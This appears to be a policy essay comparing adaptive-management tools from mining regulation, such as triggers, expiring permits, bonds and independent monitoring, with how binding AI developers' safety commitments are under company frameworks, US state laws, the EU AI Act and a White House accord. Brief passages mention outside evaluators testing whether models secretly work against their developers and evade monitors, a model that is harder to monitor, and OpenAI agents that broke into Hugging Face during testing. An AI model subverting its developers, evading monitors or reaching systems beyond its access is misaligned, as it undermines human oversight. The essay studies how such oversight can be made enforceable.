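Outsiders may soon be able to check more of OpenAI's account. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which evaluate or study AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine monitoring and alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will send six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this.

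In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to embed evaluators with the same access as employees. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the deal falls short of that pledge. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers how any removals affect its conclusions.

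## What makes a promise to adjust binding?

OpenAI's rule for pausing work has a threshold, a deadline and a defined response, but OpenAI can rewrite it at any time. A mining company with such a rule in its permit can't change it without someone else's agreement. Even a permit is not enough if its requirements are too weak. At Pinedale, officials were able to follow the plan while the deer declined because it never required them to slow the drilling.

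The company that wanted to mine beside a lake asked officials to believe that it would monitor the water, that the monitoring would detect harm in time, that someone would act, and that the action would work. Environmental law has tools that make each of these more likely, but most of these tools help with only one or two.

### Triggers with a fixed response

A trigger with a fixed response makes it more likely that someone will act. Nie and Schultz (2011), in *Decision-making Triggers in Adaptive Management*, call triggers "pre-negotiated" commitments because the parties agree on the response before they know the monitoring results. They compare triggers to traffic lights. A red light marks a legal limit that nobody may cross. A yellow light means a protected resource is being harmed, so the agency should add mitigation or slow extraction. A green light means conditions are good enough for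 more development. Pinedale had a yellow-light trigger, but slowing extraction in response was optional.

Nie and Schultz examined eight cases in which US federal and state agencies used triggers. Crossing a trigger set off a detailed, legally binding action in some cases, but only opened up a vague range of possible measures in others. Agencies can choose to make their own commitments enforceable, so the law did not force them to leave the response vague.

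They also found that most of the plans were really contingency plans. When an agency sees a problem, it makes a change it has already chosen, without finding out the cause. Not knowing the cause matters less when the aim is protection. A rule that stops a mine's discharge when selenium rises will help the fish even if nobody learns which waste heap the selenium came from. But if the selenium comes from an older mine upstream, the rule will keep stopping discharge from the wrong mine.

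Alberta's security programme for mines is a working example. An oil sands operator must deposit money if the estimated value of its reserves falls below three times the estimated cost of closing the mine. In 2026 the Fort Hills mine fell below that ratio. It had also reclaimed less land than planned, which requires a separate deposit. Its owner posted $0.5 billion, according to *The 2026 Mine Financial Security Program Update* (Yewchuk, 2026). The programme's rules set both the threshold and the response, so officials didn't have to negotiate the response. Such rules are easier to write for deposits than for drilling, though, because a formula can set the amount of a deposit.

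### Approvals that run out, and harsh defaults

A mine with a permanent permit can keep running simply because the regulator is too busy, nervous or short of evidence to act. If the permit ends after five years unless the company shows that the lake is healthy, the mine closes unless the company provides that evidence. The company then has a reason to collect good data, because gaps in the evidence count against it.

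The US Clean Water Act limits permits for discharging pollution to five years, but many last longer in practice. If a company applies for renewal on time and the agency doesn't decide before the expiry date, the old permit normally stays in force. Critics call these "zombie permits". An expiry date therefore does little if a permit continues whenever the agency is slow to decide.

Short permits also have a drawback, because a company that could lose its permit in five years may struggle to borrow for a treatment plant that takes twenty years to pay off. Stating the conditions for renewal in advance reduces this problem, but some risk of losing the permit has to remain for the deadline to be binding.

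The law professor Bradley Karkkainen has argued for a more general version of this idea, which he calls a penalty default. The law sets a harsh rule that applies unless the parties produce something better, which gives them a strong reason to do so. The Endangered Species Act's ban on harming protected animals works this way, because a landowner has to offer a habitat conservation plan to escape it.

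The "No Surprises" rule reversed the default once the landowner had her permit, so she had good reason to write a plan but little reason to improve it.

The reclamation deposit at Fort Hills is a smaller penalty default that applies during the life of the mine. An operator that puts off restoring land must deposit money instead. Yewchuk notes a weakness, which is that the operator proposes its own targets. It could avoid the deposit by promising to restore very little.

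### Growing in stages

Staged approval lets a project expand only after good results. This helps because regulators become reluctant to close a project once a company has built it.

In the earlier numerical example, a regulator who put the chance of harm at 50% would have refused the project before construction but left it running afterwards. Suppose she instead approves a tenth of the project, and after the first results she again puts the chance of harm at 50%. She would leave that tenth running because the money for it has already been spent, but she would refuse the other nine tenths because nobody has paid for them yet. Staging limits the bias towards carrying on to the part already built, though it doesn't remove it.

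The example assumes that harm grows in proportion to the project and shows up at a small scale, but either assumption may be false. A river's fish may survive the selenium from one mine pit but die out after the fourth, and even a small reservoir floods its valley all at once.

A tidal turbine called SeaGen began work in 2008 in Strangford Lough, a sea inlet in Northern Ireland with a protected population of seals. At first, staff had to stop the rotors whenever they detected a seal nearby. As monitoring showed no major harm, regulators let the company keep the rotors running with seals at closer distances. This was a green light in Nie and Schultz's sense, because the company earned looser conditions through its monitoring results. The salmon farms in the New Zealand case also had to start small and earn permission to use more feed.

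### Monitoring that the operator doesn't control

Independent monitoring improves the chance that somebody will notice harm and report it. It matters who collects the data, who pays and who can see the results. A regulator can choose the laboratory and have the operator pay for it, as long as the operator pays in advance and can't withhold the money after a bad result.

Ekati, a diamond mine in Canada's Northwest Territories, has had an independent monitoring agency since 1997. Although the mine's owner pays for most of its work, the agency publishes its own reports and recommendations. This has made the mine easier to watch, but the agency can't order the company to do anything.

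Funding is often the weak point. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Making Good Use of Adaptive Management* attributes part of adaptive management's poor record to annual budgets, and notes that the method has few documented successes. It supported a 2011 bill to require adaptive management in Chesapeake Bay, with a new plan every three years and annual reports to Congress, but also wanted the bill to commit long-term money. At Pinedale, a lump sum paid before the first well was drilled could have protected monitoring from cuts when drilling fees were low.

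### The right to sue

If outsiders can sue, a promise doesn't depend entirely on the regulator's willingness to enforce it. Such lawsuits led to the extra spill for young salmon on the Columbia River.

The right to sue is most useful when the promise is precise and the data are public. Under the Clean Water Act, people affected by a discharge can sue a company that violates its permit. Many of these permits set numerical limits, and companies have to report their discharges, so a plaintiff can often prove the violation from the company's own figures. A similar right would have achieved little at Pinedale, because officials there were following the plan.

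But the threat of lawsuits also discourages agencies from adjusting, as Ruhl complained. It is hard to let outsiders challenge an agency's failure to act without also letting them challenge every change it makes.

### A model statute

Craig and Ruhl tried to solve this problem in a draft law, the Model Adaptive Management Procedure Act. It governs agencies, so it would affect a mining company only through the agency that regulates it. An agency would go through these steps:

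1. It shows, in a public rulemaking, that the problem suits adaptive management. Among other things, the agency must have several options to choose between, indicators that it can measure, and effects that it can observe within ten years.
2. It publishes a plan with goals, threats, indicators, a monitoring method and the results it expects. The plan must include "abort indicators", which are measurements so bad that the agency should stop what it is doing, and "finished indicators", which mean that the measures have worked.
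3. It carries out the plan, publishing its monitoring data at least every six months and a progress report every year.
4. It ends the plan when it reaches either set of indicators or when time runs out. The limit is five years unless the law allows longer or the agency has clear and convincing evidence that it needs longer.
5. It writes the next plan, which must explain what it has learned and justify each change.

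In return, the agency gets considerable protection from lawsuits. Opponents have 90 days to challenge the decision to use adaptive management and 30 days to challenge each plan. After that, courts mostly stay out until the plan ends. People can still sue if the agency is more than two months late with its data, if conditions reach the abort indicators, if a severe and unforeseen event disrupts the plan, or if the agency abandons the plan. They need clear and convincing evidence to force an end to the plan, and they generally pay their own legal costs even if they win. If they claim that the agency has abandoned its plan and the court disagrees, they also pay the agency's costs.

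The entry test is the best part. It would probably have excluded the end pit lakes at Kearl, since nobody could observe their performance within ten years. The flooding at Muskrat Falls would also be hard to fit into a process that depends on choosing again later.

The exemptions are harder to defend. Once an agency enters the process, its plans are normally exempt from other statutes, including NEPA and the Endangered Species Act, unless the law authorising the work provides otherwise. The Endangered Species Act allowed Judge Wanger to reject the smelt plan. Craig and Ruhl offer the exemption as a reward for rigorous planning, but it could remove an outside limit and leave the agency with indicators it chose itself. Opponents can object that the abort indicators are too lenient, but only within 30 days, before monitoring has produced any results.

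The agency can also continue past an abort indicator if it can attribute the bad result to an unexpected and temporary disturbance. That exception is reasonable, since nobody should scrap a good plan over one freak storm, but agencies that don't want to stop will look for a disturbance to blame.

### Two clauses for the same river

Imagine a mine whose waste rock leaches selenium into a river. The numbers here are invented. A weak permit clause might read:

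> The operator will monitor selenium in the river and, where necessary, apply adaptive management measures in consultation with the regulator.

A strong clause could read:

> Before mining begins, the operator shall build a water treatment plant and prove that it works. A laboratory chosen by the regulator and paid in advance by the operator shall sample the river weekly at Station 4 and publish each result within seven days. If four consecutive samples average more than 3 micrograms of selenium per litre, the operator shall, within 30 days, send all mine water through the plant and stop adding waste rock. It may add waste rock again only after the average has stayed below 2 micrograms for six months and the regulator has published its reasons for agreeing. If the operator misses the 30-day deadline, its permission to mine ends the next day and the regulator shall use the bond to run the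 plant.

| | Weak clause | Strong clause |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Selenium, somewhere in the river | Average of four weekly samples at Station 4 |
| Limit | None | 3 micrograms per litre |
| Deadline | None | 30 days |
| Response | Whatever seems necessary | Treat all mine water and stop adding waste rock |
| Decider | Operator and regulator, in private | Nobody needs to decide to stop; the regulator decides whether to restart and publishes its reasons |
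| Default if nobody acts | Mining continues | Permission ends and the bond pays for treatment |

The operator could obey the weak clause for forty years without treating any water, but under the strong clause it would have to treat the water or lose the mine.

The limit of 3 micrograms has to be low enough for treatment to take effect before selenium harms the fish. Suppose fish begin to suffer at 5 micrograms, selenium can rise by 0.5 a month, and treatment can take up to four months to take effect after the river reaches the limit. The limit can then be no higher than 5 − (4 × 0.5) = 3. If the operator could cut the delay to two months, a limit of 4 would be just as safe, so a company can justify a looser limit by responding faster.

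Building the plant first is important because rain will keep washing selenium out of the existing heaps even if the mine stops adding waste rock. At Muskrat Falls, officials were still deciding whether to cap the wetlands when the contractor left with its machinery. An operator that already has a working plant can't run out of time in the same way.

The Environmental Law Institute's *Irreconcilable Differences or Comfortably Compatible?* (2022) lists five elements of a good plan: clear goals, a baseline, thresholds, monitoring and response actions. The strong clause would need a baseline, because a limit of 3 makes little sense if the river carried 2.9 before the mine opened. The list omits a default for when nobody acts, which may be the most important line in the table.

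### How large does a bond have to be?

Financial assurance, often called a bond, is money or a guarantee that an operator provides in advance to pay for clean-up or correction. It can make the operator more willing to do the work, and it gives the regulator money to do it if the operator won't or can't.

Suppose a correction would cost the operator 40 million, and if it refuses, there is a 25% chance that the regulator will take its bond. Refusing then costs the operator 25% of the bond on average, so correction is cheaper only if the bond is more than 40 million ÷ 0.25 = 160 million. With a bond of 60 million, refusing would cost 15 million on average, and the operator would save an average of 25 million by leaving the river polluted.

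| Chance that the regulator takes the bond | The bond must exceed |
|---|---|
| 25% | 160 million |
| 50% | 80 million |
| 75% | 53 million |
| 90% | 44 million |
| 100% | 40 million |

This assumes that the operator cares only about average cost, loses the whole bond, and faces no other penalty. A company that fears for its reputation or its other permits would need less incentive to keep its promise, while one close to bankruptcy might need more.

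Regulators can't rely on the size of a bond alone, because a larger bond can make enforcement less likely. An official may hesitate to take 160 million from a local employer over a 40 million repair. If the chance of collection falls from 25% to 15%, the average cost of refusing the repair falls from 40 million to 24 million, and the operator no longer has a reason to make it. A smaller bond that the regulator reliably collects is probably better.

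The form of the bond affects how reliably a regulator can collect it. The Alberta Energy Regulator's *Updated Requirement for Surety Bonds* (2025) allows cash, bank letters of credit, and only one type of insurer's bond, which is meant to pay out on demand. A regulator that has to win a long argument with an insurer before collecting may have to leave the river untreated in the meantime.

*Alberta’s mine financial security programme*, an older conference paper by Powter, reports that Alberta had used reclamation security for only one failed coal company, Smoky River Coal in 1999, and never for an oil sands mine. The province can use the security only after a company defaults, so this record isn't evidence that officials are lenient, but it does mean that the system had hardly been tested.

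### What Alberta's mines have lodged

The province's mines would cost far more to close than their owners have set aside. These are the official figures, in Canadian dollars:

| Year | Estimated cost of closing the mines | Security held | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $31.4 billion | $1.5 billion | 4.7% |
| 2022 | $33.7 billion | $1.6 billion | 4.6% |
| 2023 | $47.3 billion | $1.7 billion | 3.6% |
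| 2024 | $57.3 billion | $1.7 billion | 3.0% |
| 2025 | $52.7 billion | $2.6 billion | 4.9% |
| 2026 | about $55.7 billion | about $4.6 billion | about 8% |

The figures to 2023 come from the Alberta Energy Regulator, those for 2024 from ABLawg (2025), and those for 2025 from Yewchuk and Olszynski (2025), in *The 2025 Mine Financial Security Program Update*. The 2026 totals are the 2025 totals plus the $3 billion rise in liability and the $2 billion in new security that Yewchuk reports.

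The share covered has more than doubled in two years, but about $51 billion remains unsecured. Most of this gap is by design, because an operator starts building up full security only when its mine has less than 15 years of reserves left. It adds about a tenth of the estimated closure cost each year, so that the whole sum should be in place when six years remain. Only Syncrude's Mildred Lake and Aurora North mine has reached this stage, and Syncrude posted $0.9 billion in 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2026. No oil sands operator had added any security in the ten years before that.

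Until then the province relies mainly on the bitumen still in the ground, which it valued at $601 billion in 2026, almost eleven times the estimated closure costs. This is defensible while oil sells well, since an owner with decades of profit ahead is unlikely to abandon the site. The programme also leaves companies with money to invest, and the Alberta Energy Regulator describes it as a balance between protecting the public and making the most of industry's opportunities.

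But the bitumen could lose much of its value just when the province needs the security. The official valuation fell by 12% in one year. If oil prices dropped sharply, several mines could fall below the ratio of three at once, and the province would be asking companies for billions just after they had become poorer. Yewchuk and Olszynski expect the programme to fail in that case. The Alberta Wilderness Association, a conservation group, argues that investors in a declining industry will pay for the clean-up only if they still expect to earn more than it costs. It wants the security to match the damage already done.

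The province has backed down before. During the COVID pandemic, it suddenly changed the calculation to collect less, according to Yewchuk and Olszynski. The Fort Hills deposit in 2026 shows that the trigger can work for one mine in a fairly good year, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen in a bad year.

Outsiders can't easily check the estimates either. The regulator publishes totals but not the closure cost of each mine, and both it and the industry have refused First Nations' requests for outside scrutiny. The official total rose by 70% between 2022 and 2024 and then fell by 8%, with only brief explanations. Syncrude's estimate became public by accident when its security, which had to be a tenth of the closure cost, reached $1.07 billion in 2025. Anyone could then work out that the estimate was about $10.7 billion.

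Part of the 2026 increase came from the cost of end pit lakes, which the panel at Kearl had accepted as feasible. Most of the lakes don't exist yet, and the province is still learning how much they will cost.

Alberta has proposed stricter rules for new oil and gas wells. Under a bill introduced in November 2026, the company responsible for a well drilled after 1 April 2027 would pay up to $50,000 at the start and then equal annual amounts for up to ten years. The money would stay with the well if the company sold it, and Osler's *Alberta's New Program Announcements Signal Continued Policy Change* (2026) explains that creditors couldn't claim it in a bankruptcy. The province already has more than 7,000 wells waiting for a proper shutdown. McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill 42* (2026) notes that the bill leaves most of the important details to later regulations and wouldn't change the rules for mines.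 But the bill would collect money while a well is still earning.

### The cost of tying people's hands

All of these devices take away some discretion, which agencies value for good and bad reasons. Nie and Schultz give the US Forest Service's planning rules of 2005 and 2008 as an example. The Forest Service said it needed more flexibility to practise adaptive management. It made its forest plans "strategic and aspirational", excused them from NEPA analysis and dropped a firm standard for keeping wildlife populations viable. Some critics thought it was using the language of adaptive management as cover for removing the standards.

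A rigid trigger can also be a mistake. It may use the wrong measure, as at Pinedale, where the Mesa deer were compared with a herd that included them. It can also prevent learning. At Strangford Lough, staff kept stopping the turbine when seals approached, so researchers learned little about how seals behave near moving rotors, which was what had made people nervous about the turbine.

To address this problem, the parties should have to reconsider their triggers on a schedule, as Craig and Ruhl's five-year limit requires, using data that outsiders can also see. Writing more detailed triggers won't solve it. The strong selenium clause also allows some adjustment. It fixes the limit on selenium but not the design of the treatment plant, so the operator can keep looking for a cheaper one.

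Allowing revision is also risky, because a company will ask to loosen a trigger just as it is about to cross it. Making triggers easier to tighten than to loosen would help. For example, a regulator might be able to tighten a limit by publishing a notice, but need new evidence and a public hearing to loosen it, with the old limit in force until she decides. This would sometimes keep a pointless rule in force for a year or two, but that seems acceptable where the harm would last for decades.

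Regulators may also waive a trigger, as Alberta in effect did when it changed its formula. Published monitoring makes a waiver visible, and a right to sue lets someone challenge it. Automatic expiry helps too, because the regulator must then act publicly to save the company, rather than quietly fail to enforce a rule. A legislature can still change the law, but these measures can force it to do so openly.

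Bonds are of little use against irreversible harm. A bond can pay to treat a river for fifty years, but not to bring back a fish that lived only there. At Kearl, a bond could have paid for a new marsh but not a new peatland, because nobody knew how to build one. A very large bond might deter a company from taking the risk, but only if the company believes it could be held responsible and still has something to lose when the harm appears. Triggers work only if some warning comes before the damage is done. Staging can help if a small version of the project gives that warning. If there will be no warning, officials have to decide before approval whether they could accept the loss.

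## How binding are AI developers' promises today?

OpenAI and Anthropic have revised their safety frameworks since 2025, and both now make some of their promises depend on what competitors do.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the safety framework under which the company later rated Astra's hacking abilities as critical. When OpenAI announced this version in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached four conditions. OpenAI would first:

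1. rigorously confirm that the risks had actually changed;
2. publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
3. assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
4. still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Such a clause is understandable, because refusing dangerous help to OpenAI's customers protects fewer people if anyone can get the same help from a rival's model. The second condition is also better than most of the promises in Alberta's mining approvals, because outsiders would at least learn that the safeguards had changed.

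But OpenAI decides whether it has met the conditions, and the third is weaker than it looks because small increases in harm can add up. Suppose a rival's unprotected model helps 1,000 criminals, and relaxing OpenAI's safeguards would help another 50. OpenAI might reasonably call that 5% increase too small to matter. If four more developers reason the same way and each adds 50, the total rises by 25%, although no single company's change seemed meaningful. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

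OpenAI may not keep the conditions when it rewrites the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, came close to a trigger with a fixed response. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy set required safeguards for each level of capability, and Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

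Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- The thresholds were hard to read. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial was also ambiguous. By the time such trials end, more powerful models are available.
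- One company may be unable to build some of the safeguards. A RAND report described the strongest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".
- Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.

Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), also argues that if one developer pauses and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The policy acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. In a remark to TIME that Semafor repeated, an executive questioned whether unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

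These are serious reasons, and Anthropic was candid about them. It could have kept the pledge and defined the later safeguards so loosely that it could always meet them, but it thought that would undermine the policy's spirit. The timing is still uncomfortable, because two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) had reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic describes the rewrite as a deliberate change made before it reached the higher levels, but a company that wanted to avoid a trigger would also change it at that point.

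### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic now commits to delaying its work in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models. It uses that term for models that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or that are helping to roughly double the pace of AI progress.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety. It will then delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

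That does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, when a developer would be most tempted to skip safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then. Similarly, the land agency at Pinedale had committed only to recommending a change to drilling.

Anthropic has gone further than its policy requires. Besides the pauses it announced in August, it delayed the early training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any security incident, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026). Anthropic has therefore continued to pause since dropping the pledge, but outsiders can no longer count on it to do so.

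The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy must propose any change, and the board must approve it. The board must also consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Anthropic has to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and log the changes. It revised the policy four times between February and July 2026. Some of these changes made the policy stricter. In April, for example, the trust gained the power to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports.

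Earlier revisions show why people worry about a company that can edit its own rules. In 2024 Anthropic admitted finishing a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the interval to six months because Anthropic thought the short deadline led to rushed, lower-quality tests. In May 2025, the same month it first activated its third level of safeguards, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the threats didn't warrant this protection. Both explanations are plausible, but Anthropic didn't need outside approval for either change.

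Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI lab's safety commitments worthless. Calling them worthless goes too far, because Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to build filters that block dangerous biological and chemical requests, and it has kept them. The pledge seems to have worked while the safeguards were manageable, and Anthropic withdrew it before it became burdensome.

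### What the American state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these promises binding. Large developers of the most powerful models must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and how they will address those capabilities. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

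The developer, not the legislature, chooses the thresholds and the responses, much as an Alberta mine proposes its own reclamation targets. If the developer makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require the developer to hire any. The law also gives no official the power to order a model's withdrawal.

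A developer can also keep its more ambitious promises separate from the document the law requires. Anthropic addresses such laws through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Breaching the policy therefore does not automatically breach the framework, which the state can enforce.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The act also sets up a state office to oversee large developers. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a substantive standard like the ban on jeopardising a species. Amendments agreed with the governor removed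 this standard.

Illinois's SB 315 addresses the lack of an independent check by requiring audits, but only from 2028. Developers will probably have released several more generations of models by then.

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private organisations certify developers that volunteered, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. This resembles the bargain in a habitat permit. If the certificate were easy to get, developers would gain the protection while doing very little in return.

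### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act contains the strongest powers. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk. These developers must test and secure their models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

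The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict access to the model, or withdraw it from the market. A developer that fails to meet its duties or refuses such a measure faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The computing threshold only determines which models these duties cover, not when a model has become too dangerous. Under a voluntary code of practice, developers define their own risk levels and decide what risk is acceptable. So even in Europe the company usually sets the trigger for action, although an official can now reject its response.

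If a developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk during talks with the Commission, Article 93 of the Act also allows the Commission to make them binding by decision. A promise like Anthropic's old pledge could then become an obligation that the company can't drop by itself. But the duties attach to models on the European market, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested inside the company. Withdrawing a product from the market does little to reduce the risk from a model that hasn't been released to customers.

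### The White House accord

In the United States, the federal government has mostly relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page with four layers of checks:

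1. internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from gaining unintended access to computer systems;
2. an internal team that confirms the controls work and fixes problems;
3. an independent outside auditor;
4. an independent committee of the board that reads the audits and enforces repairs.

This resembles ordinary financial auditing. It covers monitoring and correction but doesn't specify how much danger would require a company to stop. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

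By early December the accord's main result was a timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to hold the first board committee meetings by the January date. The deadlines are useful because anyone can check whether the companies meet them, but a company that misses one faces no penalty.

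The accord may not stay voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving it legal force. A federal task force is also studying whether existing laws can hold AI companies liable, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several of them for possibly unfair or deceptive practices. If regulators treat a broken safety promise as deceptive, they could penalize a company even though its promise was voluntary. But they would probably punish a company that secretly broke its promise and do little about one that openly withdrew it first.

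### Embedded evaluators

OpenAI says its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are part of carrying out the accord. According to ITPro, the evaluators may receive source code, training data, unfinished models and access to the monitoring systems, depending on what each study needs.

Apollo's study is the clearest example of what this might achieve. It will test four claims that OpenAI would need to be true:

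- training did not reward models for subverting their developers;
- hard tests do not provoke subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The fourth claim is already in some doubt, since OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor.

Apollo will publish two reports, but it can't use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Goodfire will also publish findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

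This is much better than relying on the company's account alone. But the evaluators can't order OpenAI to stop, so their main leverage is publicity, as at the Ekati diamond mine. Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord but not Altman's stronger pledge. He reads this as a retreat and hopes the first round will lead to fuller access.

### Safety cases before training

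In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety documentation at an earlier stage, before training continues on the most advanced models. It also published initial guidelines on technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigation, and said it was working on a framework to codify them. OpenAI acknowledged that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has seen before.

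OpenAI has begun to do some of this. In a November policy statement, it described a process that requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and accepted that this would slow its releases, IT之家 reported. OpenAI runs the process and judges the evidence itself.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further by proposing shared standards for the industry. Each company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed an agreed level of capability. For the first level, the evidence would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The industry could raise the limits as safety methods improved. This would reverse the usual burden of proof, because a developer that couldn't show its safeguards were adequate would have to wait. OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would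 play.

### The promises compared

| Promise or law | Threshold for danger | Required response | Independent check | Penalty | Can an outsider order withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Set by OpenAI | Safeguards, which it may adjust if a rival has none | Evaluators, by agreement | None | No |
| Anthropic's policy | Set by Anthropic | A strong argument for safety; delay in two situations | Outside review in some cases | None | No |
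| California SB 53 | Set by the developer | Follow its own framework | Not required | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Set by the developer | Follow its own framework | State oversight office, but no required audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| EU AI Act | Mostly set by the developer | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Commission or its experts | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Yes, the Commission |
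| White House accord | None | Fix problems that audits find | Auditor due by 31 December | None | No |
| OpenAI's proposed standards | Agreed by the industry | Prove safeguards before going further | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

Illinois would add an audit starting in 2028. A judge might also restrict a developer under other laws, as California's attorney general is requesting in his suit against OpenAI.

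### Closing the gaps with existing tools

The most common gap is that the developer decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic's biological tests gave ambiguous results, the company had to choose whether to treat its model as dangerous or safe. It chose caution and added the safeguards, but a company under more pressure could have concluded from the same results that its model was safe.

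An outside body could decide instead whether a threshold has been crossed, under a rule that an ambiguous result counts as a crossing. Anthropic accepts in its own policy that third parties would probably be the best judges of whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. The outside body would need to be financially independent, because if developers can choose among private certifiers, the most lenient may win the most customers. A regulator could assign the auditor and collect the fee, as it can choose the laboratory that tests a mine's water.

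Approvals that expire would also fit existing practice. Anthropic has promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. A law could let it keep selling a model only while it had a current report that an outside reviewer had found adequate. If the report was late or the reviewer rejected it, Anthropic would lose permission without anyone having to prove that the model was dangerous. The law would also need to set a deadline for the reviewer and limit extensions, or models would keep running on expired approvals, as many American factories do.

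Developers already use staged access, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking abilities. A law could let them widen access only after showing an outside body the results of the previous release. The first stage would have to come before training or testing, because several of the 2026 incidents began during those steps. Safety cases would be most useful at this first stage.

Fines are the weakest part of the American laws. Suppose that keeping a promised safeguard would delay a model by a month and cost the developer $100 million. A single $1 million fine in California would be only 1% of that, even if the company were certain to be caught skipping the safeguard. If the developer had a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the largest EU fine would be $600 million, so skipping the safeguard would cost more on average than the delay if the company thought its chance of paying that fine was above about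 17%. The delay cost and turnover are invented, and the comparison leaves out lawsuits, repeated violations and damage to reputation, which may matter more. It also assumes the maximum fine, which regulators may hesitate to impose.

A developer could instead deposit money before training a model and lose the deposit for missing a deadline to fix a problem. Like a mine's bond, this would work only for failures that can be repaired, such as a broken shutdown control, so it would have to supplement the power to stop a model.

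### Competition

Both companies object that binding only one developer may achieve little. This is a strong objection to unilateral promises, but it also supports laws that bind every developer. OpenAI seems to agree. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for government measures that shift companies' incentives and make companies easier to monitor and coordinate.

A law in one country can't bind developers everywhere, though the EU can reach foreign companies that want to sell there. Rules that only rich companies can afford to follow may also entrench those companies. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. California partly avoids this by putting its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither the EU's reach nor California's threshold solves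 the problem of a government that wants its own developers to move faster.

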